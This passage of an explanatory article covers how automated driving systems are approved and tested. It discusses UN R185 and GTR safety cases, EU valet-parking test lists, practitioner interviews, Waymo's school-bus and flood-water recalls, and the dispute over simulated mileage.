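- run a safety management system, meaning the company's own processes for finding and controlling hazards;
- validate the ADS with virtual, track and real-world tests;
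- document a safety case showing that the ADS can safely perform the whole driving task;
- monitor the vehicles after deployment and report on their safety.

AI-driven vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, notes that the draft doesn't reduce safety to a single performance threshold. The manufacturer therefore has to argue what a competent driver would achieve in, say, a cut-in at 20 metres, and the choice of driver model can change whether the vehicle meets the standard.

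Scenarios enter the approval process mainly through the manufacturer's own analysis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that, under the drafts of May 2026, regulators audit this analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under R185, and a designated assessor may do so under the GTR. Reasonably foreseeable conditions serve as the denominator in a coverage measure, but two reviewers can disagree about which conditions qualify. A snow-covered lane marking is plainly foreseeable in Sweden, for example, but reviewers could more easily disagree about a tornado or a fallen mattress.

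The drafters chose this approach deliberately. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority can therefore question any row of the branch above, including the judgements, which it could not do if it only watched a car pass a list of tests. To do this, it needs people who can spot a weak argument even when it is well written.

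GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* gives explanations and examples alongside the regulatory text. It covers safety cases, monitoring and the credibility of simulations. To support that credibility, a manufacturer could also point to a simulator qualified under ISO/PAS 34506. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum's working party on automated vehicles was considering a revised version of the document in September 2026.

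R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would take effect on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote. GTR 26 does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law.

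The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed both sets of rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

### A fixed list of tests for parking

The European Union relies much more on prescribed tests for one narrow use, automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off area and a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) opened the market to driverless vehicles, but only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type each year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for automated valet parking and added a list of test scenarios.

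Some of the tests check ordinary operation, in which the car has to park, return to its user, give way to other vehicles and stop when someone overrides it. In others, testers place an object in the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the top of a ramp, and check that the car stops and then continues once the path is clear. Testers also cover a sensor, put objects with weak contrast or reflective surfaces in the way, interrupt the wireless connection and disable a part of the vehicle.

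A list can work here because parking is slow and the area is small. The regulation caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires manufacturers to set their own limit to suit the site. With the half-second response and the braking of 7 m/s² from the low-sun example, a car stops within about 9 metres from 30 km/h and within 2 metres from 10 km/h. The Commission could therefore require the car to avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles that are on its path, cross it or cut in. Drivers would not accept a motorway speed limit low enough to make this requirement achievable there.

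Even this list leaves much to judgement, because its entries are functional scenarios with few fixed values. The manufacturer selects those relevant to its ODD, while the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios. The manufacturer also specifies the test object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a manufacturer specified a standing child, a pass would be no evidence that the car stops for a crawling toddler, unless the authority asked for a harder test.

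China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative said at a UN session in January 2026 that the national regulation was based on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. More detail can help two assessors reach the same verdict, but where it fixes the tests, manufacturers can tune their cars to them, which is the old objection to function-based testing.

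In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. American law requires safety standards to be objective, which is easier to achieve with a braking test than with a reviewer's opinion of a safety argument. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles that could meet this requirement. In July 2026 it was also drafting the first major federal safety guidance for developers since 2017 and had streamlined its programmes for exempting vehicles from existing standards. At the January session, the American representative announced that the United States would publish the draft GTR for public comment.

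### How companies decide that they have tested enough

Apart from the parking tests, these rules leave the manufacturer to argue that its evidence is sufficient. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each, about how they test and when they stop. The researchers identified 13 challenges in choosing scenarios, simulating accurately, running tests and deciding when the evidence is good enough.

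None of the nine practitioners described an established method for deciding when scenario coverage or realism is sufficient. They combined several criteria. One evaluated results against requirements set before a test campaign began. Another described staged releases with a mileage target for each stage. Two relied partly on engineering experience when the boundary was unclear, and two said that time and resources affected how much they tested. They could describe concrete ways to add scenarios or make simulation more realistic, but had no generally effective answer to how safe is safe enough. One who builds safety cases in GSN found the top claim hard to settle because it may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement.

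A senior engineer at a British technology company raised a problem at the bottom of the branch. Developers train a network in one software framework, then convert and compress it to run on the car's computer, and the converted network may behave differently. If it does, the 30 million clean runs tested a slightly different network from the one on the road. To address this, the companies do dedicated integration work and repeat the simulations after conversion. Another practitioner described intermittent critical failures that nobody can reproduce under identical conditions. Such failures are hard to address in a safety case because the developer can neither explain them nor show that a change has removed them.

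The sample is small and far from random. Seven of the nine participants were people the researchers already knew or contacts from earlier industry projects, and calls on social media produced none. No participant was based in the United States, where Waymo runs its driverless fleet. Song and colleagues also relied on what participants told them and did not observe the testing or inspect its records.

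None of the nine interviewees described an established method. Even with a random sample, that result would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 28% of companies have one. Still, six of the nine worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, so someone in the group would probably have mentioned a standard method if one existed.

### Failures on the road

If a driverless car does something unsafe, its safety case has a gap. The scenario library may have omitted the situation or specified the wrong required behaviour for it. The simulator may have differed from the road in a way that mattered. Or the system may have passed a test it should have failed, for instance because the test ended too early. Regulators' documents often narrow the possibilities, but they seldom describe the developer's tests, so the following diagnoses are partly inference.

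In Texas and elsewhere, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo described the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA that December.

A car has to wait for a loading school bus, but Waymo had also designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, which by its definition include school buses. The feature for clearing the way had long been in the software without causing this problem, until the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

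Waymo's tests probably included the scenario, since the cars did recognise the bus and stop. The remedy stops the software from putting the duty to clear the way above the duty to wait, which suggests that the requirement was badly specified. Before August the wrong order of priorities did no visible harm, and a change in another part of the software exposed it. Waymo's tests of the new release may also have stopped too early. Scenarios typically last around ten seconds, and children can take longer than that to board a bus. The car would have passed any test that ended once it had stopped.

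A consistency check on the requirements, like the checks researchers run on abstract scenarios, might have revealed the conflict without any simulation. Someone would have had to write both rules formally and notice that both apply to a school bus.

Field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past a bus. Waymo identified the cause in October and finished updating all 3,067 vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. It knows of 12 citations connected with the fault but no collisions, so a safety case based only on crashes would have missed the problem.

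School officials in Austin pointed to at least three more incidents after the update, The Washington Times (2025) reported. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, describes a different kind of incident there in January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

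The car was right to stop, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. A simulation of the software alone cannot reproduce this failure, and the software will pass a simulation that always supplies correct answers. The safety case therefore needs another branch covering how often remote agents make mistakes and what the car should do when an answer contradicts its own sensors. Outsiders can't easily judge such a branch. Senator Edward Markey asked companies about their remote operators and found that the companies differed on where operators work, what qualifications they have and how much delay the connection may have. In a March 2026 letter, his office asked NHTSA to investigate (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

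On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which Waymo cars on faster roads may slow for such water but not stop.

Perception worked in this case, but the planned response was too weak, so more realistic images of water would not have helped. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and the developers may have weighed that risk against the danger of the water, although the recall report does not explain the choice. Unlike the school bus fault, this one did not begin with a particular release. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and goes back to March 2022, so the behaviour had persisted through four years of testing and driving. A test for it would have needed water deep enough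 to be dangerous and a requirement that the car stop.

Waymo responded on the same day by restricting where and when its cars drive, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May. In safety-case terms, the company left the driving system as it was and narrowed the top claim. This is quick and far better than leaving the cars unrestricted. But the claim now depends on predicting which roads will flood, and no driving scenario can provide the evidence needed for those predictions.

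**Emergency scenes.** In a letter dated 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter contains no company names or numbers, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

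NHTSA insisted that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases", and it called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, the term ISO 21448 uses. Such an insufficiency can have several causes, which probably differ between incidents. A car that doesn't react to a flare may not have recognised it, which suggests a perception fault or a scenario library without flares. If a car detects the cones but still drives between them, the fault is in planning.

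Blocking an ambulance is harder to catch in testing. When an ADS cannot determine what to do, it usually stops, and a car that stops gently in front of a fire station will pass any test that scores only collisions and near misses. Developers would have to add a criterion, such as how many seconds the car delays the crew, and then simulate firefighters who wave, shout and drive on the wrong side of the road.

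NHTSA told developers to concentrate resources on the problem immediately and called them to meetings by the end of the month. Texas's own rules will require licensing and emergency response plans (EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026)). With a response plan, a fire crew knows whom to call and how to move the car, which reduces the harm from a failure that the tests did not prevent.

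### The dispute over simulated miles

Companies often support their claims with the number of miles their software has driven in simulation. Sifakis argued in September 2026 that this figure has no technical value unless they explain how simulated miles correspond to real ones. In his view, no amount of random simulated driving can provide enough evidence, because the number of possible situations is practically unlimited. He wants developers to select scenarios by criteria drawn from statistics on real traffic, so that the tests cover all hazardous situations with high probability. He says no such criteria exist yet.

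When a company announces a billion simulated miles, the total doesn't show how much useful testing was done, because that depends on the kind of miles driven. In the dense reinforcement learning experiment on a simulated motorway, each kilometre of deliberately dangerous traffic was worth about 2,100 ordinary ones. Repeating a kilometre on an empty road in good weather with the same software adds almost nothing.

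But the same experiment partly answers the objection, because the researchers calculated how their simulated distance corresponded to ordinary driving. That conversion was only as good as their traffic model. To assess a developer's simulated mileage, others need to see its traffic model, its selection method and its checks against the road, not just the number of miles.

The developers reply that they do not rely on simulation alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that deploying automated vehicles safely at scale takes more than better AI, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo combines scenario tests with hazard analysis, supervised driving and gradual expansion. Most practitioners in Song and colleagues' study also described complementary layers of testing. Simulation covers rare and dangerous situations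 cheaply, test tracks add real sensors and vehicles, and public roads expose vehicles to situations nobody thought to simulate.

The layers give more protection when they miss different faults. If simulation, track tests and supervised driving each miss 10% of faults, independently of one another, only one fault in 1,000 gets through all three. In the worst case, they miss exactly the same faults and one in ten gets through. If all three require only that the car stops for a school bus, for example, they will all miss a car that stops and then sets off again too soon. The school bus fault reached the public road despite Waymo's earlier layers. Field monitoring, which is also a layer, then caught it, so the approach eventually worked, but only after cars had passed buses that were loading children.

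The two sides also disagree about how safe is safe enough. Sifakis wants failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour for safety-critical tasks, which he considers impossible with current AI components. Developers and the UN rules instead compare the vehicle with a human driver. If a failure means a fatal event and cars average 25 mph, Sifakis's rate is one fatal event per 2.5 billion miles, about 25 times better than American drivers. Demonstrating it would take 7.5 billion miles with no fatal events, or about 36 years at 4 million miles a week. Sifakis calls the argument that AI is "good enough" for some applications a dangerous lure, and thinks nobody should deploy a system where trust is essential unless they can verify the properties that trust requires.

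Keeping a service like Waymo's off the road until it met his standard of 10⁻⁸ would leave its miles to human drivers, and Waymo's fleet has had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. This is a good argument for allowing a system with such a record. It is much weaker for a new system, whose developer can point only to the layers and has to persuade others that they work.

Developers could strengthen that case by reporting, for each failure on the road, which earlier test should have caught it and why it did not. Waymo did part of this when it checked simulated collisions against its scenario library. Such reports from several companies would show whether their layers of testing miss different faults. The in-service reporting that R185 will require could supply this information, if authorities ask why the tests missed each fault as well as what went wrong in the car.
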